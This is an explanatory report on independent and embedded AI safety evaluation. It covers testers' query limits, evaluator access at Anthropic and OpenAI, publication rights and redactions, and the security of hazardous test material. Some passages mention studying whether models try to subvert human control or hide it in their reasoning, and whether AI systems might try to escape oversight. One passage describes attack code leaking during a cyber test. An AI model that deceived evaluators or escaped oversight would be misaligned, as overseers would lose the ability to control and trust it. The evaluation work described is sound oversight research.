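Suppose testers are limited to 10,000 queries a day and an AI agent needs 500 queries to attempt one hacking task. The testers can make 100 attempts in five days. If four organisations share these equally, each gets 25. Even if all 25 fail, the agent's success rate could be as high as 11%, and at that rate an attacker who could keep trying would probably succeed before long. One organisation with sole access for 20 days could make 400 attempts. If all 400 failed, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

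Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who asks for more time or publishes an embarrassing result may worry that the developer won't invite them back.

Testing a model just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where employees use a model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

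### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided company equipment and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

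OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months |
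| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

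Goodfire's work is notable because Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. But these first assessments are mainly about what models tend to do and whether safeguards would catch it, rather than whether a model can help with a biological or chemical attack.

The access is also narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*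 (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both points seem fair. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's tests are any good, so it needs the tests and their transcripts more than it needs Slack. Conversations with staff could help Apollo examine its claim about internal use, because they could reveal incidents that the monitors missed.

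### What evaluators may publish

Older contracts gave developers a lot of control. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing, and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential.

The new agreements give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

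Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what access it requested and was refused, and will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under.

METR's first large report after the Anthropic announcement was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under these terms, METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

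Deep access allowed METR to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Knowing that a competent outsider had checked the work might be enough for a simple measurement, but when the evidence is ambiguous, other experts may want to weigh it themselves. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment,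 because it has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

### Who should hold dangerous test material

Few people can safely hold hazardous test material, such as expert questions about pathogens. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact hazardous details that aren't essential to a result, and share the most sensitive reports only with evaluators that have strong security. Much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified, so only people with government clearance can write or grade the hardest nuclear tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and that the company does not publish the results.

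Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds dangerous biology questions would be a more valuable target.

Some of the material is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder cybersecurity test in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it. One AI company suggested letting its model search the open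 internet for new flaws instead, which would risk harming real systems.

Even a well-guarded test can leak. During UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of OpenAI models in July 2026, attack code ended up on the public internet, although the setup didn't work. AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The next day, the security company Irregular reported a separate incident in its own tests of OpenAI models. Giving evaluators more capable models with fewer safeguards therefore requires better-isolated tests as well as trust in the evaluators.

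Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes, such as wrong answers or questions that a search engine can answer. Publishing a sample helps only a little. Suppose a model scores 40% on 300 secret questions, with a 95% interval of about ±5.5 percentage points. If the evaluator releases 30 of them, anyone who repeats the test on that sample will get an interval of about ±17.5 points, which is too wide to confirm anything but a large error.

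A second evaluator with the right clearance could instead check all 300 questions, grade the answers without seeing the first evaluator's marks, and publish how often the two agreed. An enclave could let the second evaluator run the test without taking a copy of it. Either arrangement would expose the material to a few more people, but outsiders would not have to rely on a single organisation's word.
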